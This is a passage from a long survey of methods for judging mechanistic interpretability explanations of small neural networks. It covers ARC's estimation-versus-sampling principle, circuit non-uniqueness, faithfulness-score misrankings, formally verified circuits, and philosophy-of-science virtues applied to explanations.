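ARC published this network as an open challenge, and several people tried to explain it in the comments. One reader examined four neurons, including three of ARC's five, and found that the signals they receive from the hidden layer closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992). The coefficients depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. The reader could only partly derive this formula from the network's weights, and had not examined the other neurons or found out how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

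Another reader, Martin Keane, found that deleting almost any neuron greatly reduced accuracy, and that the network encodes its answer differently depending on whether the largest number comes before or after the second-largest. Setting all but the two largest numbers to zero made the mechanism easier to see. It also raised accuracy to 100 per cent, which suggests that the network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers.

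Someone replied to ask whether Keane could use his account to estimate the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then noticed that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable after a large input. If we know which neurons are active, we know which ReLUs pass their input on unchanged and which output zero, so he could combine the remaining steps into a single matrix for each pair of positions. His formula predicts the final activations from the two largest numbers. Because it leaves out the other eight, it describes a version of the task on which the network makes no mistakes, so it cannot by itself give the accuracy of 95.3 per cent.

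The challenge still appears to be open. ARC's later results concern random networks and other mathematical problems, and none is an estimate for this network.

### Competing with random sampling

The challenge judges an estimate by its average squared error for a given amount of computation, compared with that of random sampling. ARC considers this criterion easier to meet than the standard of full understanding used in surprise accounting, which the challenge does not require.

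If we estimate a network's accuracy p by testing it on N random inputs, the average squared error is p(1 − p)/N. The 432-weight network needs about 2,900 multiplications per sequence, so 1,000 sequences take about 2.9 million. The typical error is then √(0.953 × 0.047/1,000) ≈ 0.0067, or two-thirds of a percentage point. To match sampling, an estimator would have to be as accurate with the same computation. Using the hand-built network's 99 per cent as an estimate would give an error of 3.7 points, about the typical error from sampling 33 random sequences.

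An estimate for a single network could also be close by luck. ARC therefore suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy considerably, and averaging the estimate's squared error over many noisy copies.

In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always match sampling, which it calls the matching sampling principle. For every network design, there should be an estimator that takes the weights and an explanation, which may be about as long as the weights, and does at least as well as sampling at every level of computation.

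The principle depends on what counts as mechanistic. Suppose a function takes strings of ten bits, and a simple analysis suggests an average output of 0. The function is then tested on 100 of the 1,024 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator would give 100/1,024, or about 0.1, because it may not assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. If the output really is always 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation why, and the estimator needs that explanation before it can give an estimate of 1.

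ARC defends the principle by arguing that a surprising average must have a cause. Suppose that a circuit with 100 input bits gives 1 on 49 per cent of inputs, although a simple analysis suggests 50. The cause may be that parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, which an explanation can describe. Or perhaps only the first ten bits matter, and by chance 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations give 1. The explanation then needs to include only the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, and the estimator can check the 1,024 cases. If it had time to check only half of them, it would count the rest as 50/50 and still do slightly better than sampling.

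Someone could cheat by writing the average into the explanation. To prevent this, ARC requires the estimator to answer randomly chosen questions about the network and judges it by its average error over all of them. Unlike a verifier, the estimator may rely on the explanation without checking it.

The principle is hard to refute, because if an estimator loses to sampling, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) can reply that the explanation missed some structure. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer concedes that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". He also writes that there is no non-trivial problem yet where ARC fully understands how to use structure once someone has pointed it out.

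A stronger version of the conjecture has already failed. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that ARC had hoped mechanistic estimates could always beat sampling by a small, logarithmic factor. The team achieved this for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample does not affect the original principle, which requires only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

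### Wide random networks

The clearest success so far is for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer. The estimator is given the weights and must estimate the network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running any inputs through it.

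Their method passes a summary of the whole distribution of activations from layer to layer. For a single ReLU neuron whose input follows the standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.40, so no sampling is necessary. For a whole layer, the method tracks the averages of the activations, then how they vary together, and then higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It expresses ARC's default assumption mathematically by setting everything beyond a chosen order to zero.

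For networks with n neurons per layer, the team proved that the method can reach a given small error with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions in place of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times with four. With eight layers, the method was less efficient than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Tracking a higher order could also make the estimate worse in narrow networks. A more detailed summary therefore does not always improve the estimate, just as a more detailed explanation does not always give a tighter bound.

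The method does especially well on rare events, which are ARC's main reason for wanting to beat sampling. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples require, its typical error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. A set of 5,695 samples would usually include no such event.

Deeper networks remain a problem. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a contest for better methods that ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched in June 2026. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods for random networks with 32 layers tended to be variations on sampling. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to give methods like ARC's a better chance.

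These results test how well an estimator does when there is nothing to explain. Training adds structure to a network, and Wu, Lecomte and colleagues expect that an estimator will need access to the training process to find it. Winer supports this by noting that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its behaviour. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no study of the finished weights could explain them. ARC therefore hopes to build the explanation step by step during training.

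### Does an accurate estimate amount to understanding?

Only the estimator has to use ARC's explanations, so people need not be able to understand them. ARC expects that an explanation of a large network could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, and concedes that "interpretability" may be the wrong word for its approach. Someone who wants to know how a network finds the second-largest number would learn more from the five neurons described above than from such an explanation.

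Accuracy is also a single number, and very different explanations can lead to the same estimate. Both accounts of the permutation networks describe procedures that can get every product right, so a correct estimate of 100 per cent would not favour either. Random questions about the network would help if the answers depended on the mechanism. For the 432-weight network, one could ask for separate accuracies on sequences in which the largest number comes first and those in which it comes second. An explanation that missed the difference Keane found might get the overall accuracy right but both of these figures wrong.

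Surprise accounting is a stricter test because it counts every check and every free choice against the explanation. Researchers could use it to detect an explanation that reaches the right number by adjusting enough details. But they have to judge which checks to count and how much selection the training involved. ARC produced a convincing count for ten weights and a less certain one for 32.

Researchers can still understand part of a network without an estimate. ARC's account of how two of the neurons track the largest number follows from their weights by a short algebraic argument, and it would remain a good approximation even if nobody ever explained the rest of the network. But ARC cannot yet calculate how often the small errors in such descriptions lead to a wrong answer.

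## Networks with known or countable explanations: checking the tests themselves

When two tests disagree about an explanation, researchers can't tell which test is wrong unless they already know how the network works. Some teams have therefore used networks so small that a computer can list every candidate explanation. Others have trained networks to contain a circuit they chose in advance.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

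In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether only one explanation of a network's behaviour meets the usual standards. They trained tiny networks to compute logical functions of two binary inputs, such as XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. An explanation had to name the logic gates the network uses and the neurons that act as those gates.

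Researchers look for such explanations in two ways. In the circuit-first approach, they find a circuit that gives the same answers as the whole network when they remove everything else, then work out what its neurons compute. Here an interpretation passed if the team could split each neuron's activations into a range meaning 0 and a range meaning 1, so that the neuron always behaved like its supposed gate. In the algorithm-first approach, researchers propose an algorithm, then search for neurons that hold its intermediate results.

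The second route draws on the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if the network's activations can be translated into the algorithm's variables so that changing a variable has the same effect in both. Researchers check this with interchange interventions, in which they run the network on one input but give some neurons the activations they would have on another. They then make the matching change in the algorithm and compare the two outputs. Interchange accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the outputs agree. Unlike the swaps in causal scrubbing, which should leave the answer unchanged, these swaps should often change it.

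For example, an algorithm could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. On the input (0, 0), the first check fails and the answer is 0. If we replace the result of that check with its result on (1, 0), both checks pass and the answer becomes 1. If a network uses this algorithm, its output should also change from 0 to 1 when we replace the activations of the neurons that hold the first check with their activations on (1, 0).

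In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543. When the team started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways to match them to neurons with perfect interchange accuracy.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 on the circuit-first route and from 8 to 3,700 on the algorithm-first route. No network had exactly one explanation on the circuit-first route, and fewer than 2 per cent did on the algorithm-first route. Training a network on up to four functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but not to one. The team then trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 perfect circuits in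 its last few layers alone.

### How much the explanations differ

These totals include many explanations that barely differ. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit. In four of them, the first layer computes P, "the inputs are not both 1", and Q, "neither input is 1". A neuron R in the next layer computes "P implies Q". The four interpretations differ in what another neuron, S, computes and in whether the output depends on it:

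| Inputs | P | Q | R | S as "P or Q" | S as just P | Output as "not R" | Output as "S and not R" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two versions of S differ only when P is 0 and Q is 1, which no input produces. The two versions of the output also agree on every input.

The other main difference is that half of the 24 interpretations swap the roles of the two first-layer neurons. Each neuron can stand for either P or Q, depending on the threshold that separates 0 from 1. This suggests that both neurons have three levels of activation, for zero, one or two inputs equal to 1. Some of the ambiguity may therefore come from forcing three levels into two values.

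Interchange interventions can settle some of these cases. Taking P's activation from the input 1, 1 and Q's from 0, 0 produces the missing combination and shows how S responds. For the network that contains this circuit, the circuit-first route gave 114,230 interpretations, while the algorithm-first route gave only 12 matches, for 4 of the 56 formulas tried. The comparison is rough because the two searches covered different candidates. Two of the four formulas describe the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 swapped.

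### Whether an explanation has to be unique

In response to their result, Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. They also suggest requiring more of an explanation, for example that it account for every part of the network and justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough, because that would mean rejecting a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron. In their experiments, choosing the sparsest circuit still left more than one explanation.

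*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment in which standard statistics found responses to photographs in a dead salmon. It points out that preferring the simpler explanation cannot break every tie. If two neurons are mirror images of each other, an explanation that uses one is exactly as simple as an explanation that uses the other. The paper recommends more varied interventions and, where several explanations still fit equally well, reporting all of them. It also argues that even if a network implements one particular algorithm, as realists hold, they still need evidence that singles it out.

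Compact proofs would not help much with these networks. A two-input function has only four possible inputs, so an explanation can hardly save any computation.

### Equal accuracy with different circuits

Many explanations can fit one network, and networks that behave the same can also work differently inside. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden neurons, to report whether the number of 1s read so far is even or odd. All 30 reached 100 per cent accuracy on sequences of six digits.

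The team then looked for the neurons that carry this running result. Suppose one copy of a network reads 101 and another reads 100. The experimenter replaces the activations of some neurons in the first copy with those from the second, and the first copy then reads 011. If these neurons carry the running result, the first copy should now answer "odd", because 100 and 011 contain three 1s, instead of "even" for the four 1s in 101 and 011. There are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 combinations of three such strings, few enough to calculate the exact success rate for every set of neurons.

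At a required success rate above 90 per cent, the smallest sufficient set had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks therefore store the result differently, but the set sizes do not show how they update it. The sizes also depend on the threshold. During the training of one network, the success rate of the best three-neuron set rose past 90 per cent, so the smallest sufficient set shrank from four neurons to three, although the network's answers hardly changed.

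Here the team could calculate the success rates exactly, but in a larger network researchers have to estimate them from a sample of interventions. He, Wu and colleagues proved how many interventions this takes. Suppose that only one set of neurons exceeds the threshold τ, and that its true success rate is μ. To show that it exceeds the threshold, with at most a 5 per cent chance of wrongly making such a claim, an experimenter needs on average at least ln(20)/D interventions, where

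D = μ · ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

D is the information that each intervention provides. For a threshold of 90 per cent, the formula gives these minimums:

| True success rate | Interventions needed |
|---|---|
| 95% | 179 |
| 91% | 5,200 |
| 90.1% | 538,000 |

When the gap is small, D is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many interventions. In the team's tests on recurrent networks and language models, their procedure needed between 3.5 and 19 times the minimum number of interventions.

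A common shortcut is to estimate each circuit's success rate on a batch of prompts and compare it directly with the threshold. In language models, when the best circuit's success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, this method wrongly identified a circuit as sufficient 38 per cent of the time with 100 prompts and 16 per cent with 2,000.

Showing that a small circuit is sufficient also takes far less computation than showing that no smaller one is, since one example proves sufficiency but proving minimality requires ruling out every smaller set. In the language models the team audited, ruling out all single attention heads took about 1,000 interventions, and ruling out all pairs took between 100,000 and 300,000.

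Sometimes no number of trials can distinguish two mechanisms from their outputs alone. The team built a network of four noisy units with feedback and a chain of units without feedback that give identical outputs at a chosen delay. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

### Training a network around a known circuit

Researchers can also choose the explanation before they build the network. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know its algorithm for certain. But most of these weights are zero, and methods that work on such a network may fail on an ordinary one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used Tracr's networks as blueprints for training more realistic ones.

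They first decide which parts of the new transformer will correspond to which parts of the blueprint. Training then penalises three kinds of error:

- The new network gives a wrong answer.
- After the same interchange intervention in both networks, the new one gives a different answer from the blueprint.
- The new network's answer changes when the researchers swap activations in parts that should not belong to the circuit.

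An earlier method lacked the third penalty, which matters when parts outside the supposed circuit affect the output. Suppose that a network should compute 3x + 2 in one part, but two parts outside it add x and subtract x. The output is always right, and swaps in the first part have the expected effect. But if x is 5 and we give the part that adds x its activation for x = 1, the output falls from 17 to 13.

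The collection contains 86 networks, 85 of them based on compiled programs. The 16 that Gupta and colleagues evaluated passed both kinds of swap on every input in their validation sets. These networks' weights also look much more like those of normally trained networks than Tracr's do.

These circuits are "known" only in a limited sense. Training ensures that the intended explanation passes interchange tests, but, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out, an incompatible explanation could pass them too. The parts outside the circuit can still contribute a constant, and they may behave differently on inputs unlike those used in training.

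### Faithfulness scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers often choose between circuits by comparing their faithfulness scores. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the higher-scoring of two circuits of the same size is the better one. They used ten InterpBench networks and four language-model tasks with previously published circuits.

Starting from the known or published circuit, they exchanged between one component and 75 per cent of the components for others from outside it. Because no search method was involved, any failure to recognise the better circuit had to come from the scoring. They then measured each circuit in two ways:

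- The faithfulness score measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full network's on 100 prompts. The signals from outside the circuit come from other prompts, or the team sets them to their average or to zero.
- Held-out performance is usually the share of answers that match the full network's on 100 new prompts, always with outside signals from other prompts.

A pair counts as misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score has the worse held-out performance. The following table pools all 14 tasks. The loss is how much worse the preferred circuit performs, in percentage points, averaged over the misranked pairs:

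| Outside signals in the faithfulness score | Two edited circuits: misranked | Loss | Original and edited circuit: misranked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From other prompts | 3.7% | 2.9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| Average | 8.3% | 7.4 | 7.8% | 3.5 |
| Zero | 33.0% | 28.8 | 29.1% | 30.1 |

When activations were replaced with zeros, the score made errors large enough to matter in practice. In one InterpBench network, it misranked 72 per cent of the pairs that included the known circuit, with an average loss of 61 points. But held-out performance is always measured with natural activations from other prompts, so this comparison also changes the intervention. It therefore mainly shows that results with zeros are a poor guide to results with natural activations.

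When both measures use signals from other prompts, they disagree less often and mostly by small amounts, although more than 1,400 of the roughly 7,700 misranked pairs of edited circuits involved a loss of at least five points. Some disagreements are unavoidable because the measures assess different things. Suppose the network gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.55 and the alternative 0.45. A circuit that reverses these probabilities gives the wrong answer, but its divergence from the network, which determines the score, is only 0.02. A circuit that gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.95 agrees with the network's answer but has a divergence of 0.69.

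The team also compared circuits found by four automatic search methods. On the language-model tasks, the score misranked 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method, even with signals from other prompts. The average losses were only one or two points, probably because most of the circuits a method finds perform similarly.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which make the circuit work under conditions that never occur in the full network. For 100 misranked pairs, they searched for outside signals that would correct the ranking when restored to their normal values. They found such signals for 96 pairs, and the corrections held on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of outside signals was enough. However, the restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute itself, so restoring them helps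 diagnose the misrankings but does not provide a better score.

Held-out performance doesn't identify the right mechanism either. In one InterpBench network, the circuit that its makers had trained into it agreed with the full network on 97.8 per cent of answers, while circuits from one search method agreed on 100 per cent. Choosing by behaviour alone would have meant rejecting the known circuit.

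Other choices researchers make also affect the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven of them and concludes that evidence from circuits is not robust to such reasonable changes in method.

### Circuits with proven guarantees

If a score depends on which replacement values the researchers use, one remedy is to prove that the circuit works for a whole range of them. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) does this for small image-recognition networks, with two guarantees. The first is that the circuit's outputs stay within a chosen distance of the full network's for every input in a small region around given images. The second is that they stay within that distance on the given images when the removed parts are set to any values that inputs from such a region could produce.

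To prove the first guarantee, they join the network and the circuit into one network with a shared input. They use existing verification software to prove that the two sets of outputs never differ by more than the limit. To find the circuit, they start with the whole network and remove one component at a time, as long as the proof still succeeds.

The following results are for the first guarantee. The ordinary method is the same search, except that it checks only sampled inputs:

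| Images | Ordinary circuits that meet the guarantee | Size, ordinary | Size, proven | Time per proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proven circuits meet the guarantee because the search accepts only circuits that do. They are only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits, but the ordinary search takes less than a second. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zeros or averages met the second guarantee.

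Hadad and colleagues also show that "minimal" can mean several things. Suppose a network combines six parts by XOR, and the parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and 0. Equal values cancel, so the output is x₂. The first three parts form a correct circuit, and removing any one of them breaks it. But removing both the second and third leaves the first, which is still correct. The second and fourth parts also form a correct circuit, and neither works alone. A search that removes one part at a time could therefore stop at a circuit larger than necessary.

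This cannot happen if adding components never breaks a correct circuit. The team proved that requiring both guarantees together ensures this property under certain conditions. The one-at-a-time search then ends with a circuit that contains no smaller correct one, though there may be several such circuits.

Unlike compact proofs, these proofs show that a circuit agrees with the network near certain inputs, whether or not the network's outputs are correct. They also don't have to take less computation than running the network. They don't show what the components compute, and verification software can't yet handle the largest current models.

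### Comparing explanations without finding them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask only whether two networks have the same explanation. Because many explanations can fit one network, they compare families of networks. They count two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Their test makes variants of each network by changing parts outside its circuit, which should not change the explanation. It then measures how similar two networks are by how well a linear formula converts one's activations into the other's. If two networks work differently, each should resemble its own variants more than it resembles the other network. If they work the same way, each should be closer to its own variants only about half the time. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer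 and 1 if they are closer half the time.

Sun and Toneva checked the test on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and used Gupta's training method to make 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 for pairs in which one network sorts and the other counts. The test detects broad similarities as well as exact matches, but users have to decide how similar two algorithms must be to count as one. The dispute over the clock and the pizza raises the same question.

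They also tested language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one circuit for this and Pythia models another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs of models from different families scored unexpectedly high, and the team could not explain why.

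The theory behind the test gives two bounds. If the activations of two networks are very different, their explanations must differ by at least a certain amount. If the activations are similar, the explanations can differ only by a limited amount, but this limit grows with the variety of networks that fit each explanation. A vague explanation fits many different networks, which makes the limit too loose to be informative. Both bounds assume, among other things, that small changes to a circuit cause only proportionate changes in the activations the test compares.

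The test could save work if it showed that a large model uses the same method as a small one that researchers already understand. But researchers must already know which parts lie outside the circuit to make the variants, and if they get this wrong, they could change the mechanism they are trying to compare.

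## General standards for a good explanation, applied to the permutation networks

An ablation, a faithfulness score or an accuracy bound tests one or two aspects of an explanation. Philosophers of science have long asked the broader question of how to choose between rival theories, and *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) applies their answers to neural networks. It starts from the dispute over the permutation networks, where there were no agreed criteria for choosing between the irrep account and the coset account.

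### Virtues from the philosophy of science

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanatory virtue as a property that makes an explanation more likely to be true. Researchers may reward different properties in practice. An explanation's virtues count only if it is mechanistic, which means that it describes the network itself, refers to things that really exist in it, traces the steps from cause to effect, and makes testable predictions. Someone who notices that shark attacks and ice cream sales rise together can predict one from the other without having traced the cause, which may be hot weather for both.

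The virtues come from four traditions. Bayesians treat an explanation as a hypothesis and ask how probable it makes the evidence. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn listed the properties that scientists weigh when they choose between theories. The philosopher Karl Popper required theories to be open to refutation, and the physicist David Deutsch added to this requirement. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law, which is known as the nomological view.

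| Tradition | Virtue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, Kuhnian | Accuracy | Makes the known data probable | Ptolemy's Earth-centred model fits the recorded paths of the planets |
| Bayesian | Descriptiveness | Fits each observation taken alone | Separate accounts of lightning and of compass needles |
| Bayesian | Co-explanation | Accounts for observations together | Electromagnetism covers both |
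| Bayesian | Precision | Rules out many possible outcomes | "Dropped objects accelerate at 9.8 m/s²", not just "dropped objects fall" |
| Bayesian | Power | Precision about single observations | The same rule, applied to one dropped stone |
| Bayesian, Kuhnian | Unification | Precision about how observations are related | Genetic information flows from DNA to RNA to protein in every organism |
| Bayesian | Prior | Is plausible given what we already know | A fallen pen needs no invisible aether to push it |
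| Kuhnian | Consistency | Contains no contradiction | Alice can't have forgotten a meeting and also skipped it on purpose |
| Kuhnian | Simplicity | Needs few entities, a short description or a short program | Ellipses around the Sun replace circles upon circles around the Earth |
| Kuhnian | Fruitfulness | Predicts what nobody has yet observed | Einstein predicted how far the Sun bends starlight before astronomers measured it in 1919 |
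| Deutschian | Falsifiability | Some observation would refute it | "The seasons change when Zeus feels like it" fails |
| Deutschian | Being hard to vary | Changing a detail spoils the predictions | The tilt of the Earth explains the seasons; a myth works as well with other gods |
| Nomological | Lawfulness | Appeals to general laws | All gases expand when heated at constant pressure |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi give most of these virtues a formula. Let P(x | E) be the probability that explanation E gives to the data x. Then

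co-explanation = log₂( P(x | E) / (P(x₁ | E) · P(x₂ | E) · …) )

Suppose that ten lamps are all on half the time and all off the other half, and that the explanation is a shared switch. The probability that all ten are on is 1/2. If the lamps were independent, it would be (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The ratio is 512, or 2⁹, so the shared switch provides nine bits of co-explanation.

For being hard to vary, they use the quantity

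log₂ P(x | E) − k(E)

where k(E) is the complexity of the explanation in bits. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit raises this quantity. Adding another circle to Ptolemy's model without improving the fit, for example, would lower it.

The explanation with the most virtues isn't necessarily the best one. A complete record of every arithmetic step in a network is accurate, precise, consistent and falsifiable, yet explains almost nothing. Conspiracy theories link many facts, but need a lot of special pleading to do so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They don't say how to trade off the virtues, and accept that researchers with different aims will weigh them differently.

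### How current methods rate

Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that interpretability methods tend to neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Researchers who look for circuits usually study one task at a time. They get no credit for showing that two tasks share a component, and they have few laws for predicting which circuits they will find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also wonder whether cataloguing all of a network's features differs much from naming every species of beetle without learning how beetles evolved.

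Simplicity is a problem partly because researchers measure it in different ways. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. If researchers count only the active features, an explanation that uses a longer list of narrower features does not count as more complex. If they count bits, it does, because picking one feature from 1,024 takes 10 bits and picking one from about a million takes 20. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that counting bits stopped features from splitting needlessly and gave a principled way to choose the length of the list.

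They consider compact proofs a promising approach that takes many of the virtues into account. The verifier's running time measures simplicity and the bound measures accuracy. A vague explanation gives a poor bound, and one that doesn't trace causes will generally give a vacuous one. Jaburi also co-wrote the ρ-set paper, so this favorable assessment isn't independent. A proof about one network doesn't measure whether the same idea explains many networks, so it misses unification, one of the neglected virtues. According to the paper, nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

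### Explanations as short messages

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), which Ayonrinde also co-authored, replaces the long list with two standards, faithfulness and complexity. It starts from the principle of minimum description length, which says that the best hypothesis is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data.

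A sender who has to tell a receiver what a network does can transmit an explanation followed by a list of corrections. For a network that adds modulo 59 but gets three of the 3,481 input pairs wrong, listing every answer would take about 20,500 bits. The message "it adds modulo 59" is very short, and the three corrections take about 53 bits, enough to name each pair and its wrong answer. The length of the explanation is its complexity, and the length of the corrections measures how unfaithful it is.

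This message describes only the answers, so it would fit a clock network and a pizza network equally well. Gauderis and colleagues therefore require an explanation of each part of the network, detailed enough for the receiver to rebuild what that part computes. They also have the researcher set the largest acceptable error and then look for the simplest explanation within that limit, rather than simply adding the two lengths. This is possible because the weights are known exactly, unlike the noisy data that scientists usually explain.

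The formal version uses category theory, the mathematics of how processes fit together. A diagram shows the network's parts and the connections between them. For a part f, let ⟦f⟧ be the function it computes after training. Let S(f) be the explanation someone gives of f from its place in the diagram, and C(⟦f⟧) the explanation someone gives from its behaviour. The condition is

S(f) = C(⟦f⟧) for every part f

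If a researcher labels a neuron "detects even permutations" because of its position in the network, observing the neuron must lead to the same label. A further condition, faithfulness, is that someone with only the explanation S(f) can reconstruct ⟦f⟧ with an error of at most ε. The paper argues that understanding every part in this way means understanding the whole. This is true when ε is zero, but small errors in the parts can grow when the parts are combined, as they did in the proofs for the task of finding the largest of four numbers.

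Complexity also has two components. Representation complexity is the cost of describing the diagram and the function in each box. Interpretation complexity is the cost of relating those functions to ideas that a person already has. Gauderis and colleagues calculate the first for a small classifier that takes 64 inputs and recognises two animals and two colours, charging 8 bits for a weight and 16 for each box or connection:

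| Description of the classifier | Boxes and connections | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 3 | 256 | 2,096 |
| Separate outputs for animal and colour, with a shared intermediate result | 10 | 208 | 1,824 |
| The same, with the colour output cut off from the shared result | 9 | 200 | 1,744 |

The last version is the shortest, and it shows that the network recognises colour without using what it computes about animals.

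### What the parsimony result guarantees

A shorter description of a network can be harder to understand, for example if it replaces many plain components with a few strange ones. The parsimony criterion states when the change is worthwhile. The total falls, or at least doesn't rise, exactly when

fall in representation complexity ≥ rise in interpretation complexity

This follows from defining the total as the sum of the two. Gauderis and colleagues then say that compressing the network can't make the total longer if researchers choose a code in which a shorter description never has a higher interpretation complexity.

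That guarantee depends on the quality of the code. No code is known to rank descriptions by how easily people understand them, including the one used to count bits for the classifier. The total is also an upper limit on the length of the explanation, so a lower total doesn't prove that the explanation became shorter. The approach relies on the hope that people will often recognise the regularities that a network exploits. Gauderis and colleagues call this a conjecture, and their proofs don't depend on it.

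### Formal limits on faithfulness

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) studies sparse autoencoders and transcoders, which stand in for parts of language models by imitating a layer of neurons with a few readable features. Researchers often read their explanations from these stand-ins, so an explanation can be no more faithful than the stand-in is. Despite its title, the paper doesn't prove that mechanistic explanation is impossible.

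The team first tested how stable the features are when a sentence is reworded. For the autoencoder of the small language model GPT-2, an attack that replaced one word with a synonym could leave only eight or nine of the twenty strongest features in place in the worst-affected layer. A full paraphrase left about two. Part of this instability may come from the language model itself, because its next-word prediction changed for 21 per cent of the single-synonym paraphrases.

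Ladner and Althoff then prove that their algorithm gives a valid upper limit δ on the difference between a layer and its stand-in. The limit holds for every input to the layer within a chosen range, so it bounds the kind of error that Gauderis and colleagues call ε. Training one GPT-2 autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced its limit by about 90 per cent, but the proof could guarantee for only two or three of its top twenty features that they would survive an attack. Each certificate covers one layer, and the team couldn't yet combine them into a proof about the whole model.

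The distinction between stability, faithfulness and completeness is the most useful part for comparing explanations. A stand-in that always shows the same reassuring features is stable but unfaithful. A faithful stand-in can still be incomplete if it has too few features to represent something that matters. A small δ doesn't single out one explanation, because two stand-ins with different features could both meet it. Unlike Wu and colleagues, Ladner and Althoff have no margin to compare their limit with, so their certificates don't show how often a model is right.

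Checking a property of a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so most computer scientists expect no method to be fast in every case. Practical verifiers therefore compute bounds that are safe but loose. No program can find the shortest description of every object either, so researchers can measure the length of their explanations but can't in general show that none is shorter. Gauderis and colleagues also cite a result by Sutter and colleagues that any algorithm can be matched to any network's activations if the translation between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. Faithfulness therefore means little unless researchers also limit how complicated the translation may be.

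### The three accounts compared

None of these general frameworks has been applied in full to the permutation networks. There are three accounts of those networks to compare, based on irreps, cosets and ρ-sets. In the table, "measured" means that a team obtained the result from trained networks.

| Standard | Basis | Irreps | Cosets | ρ-sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
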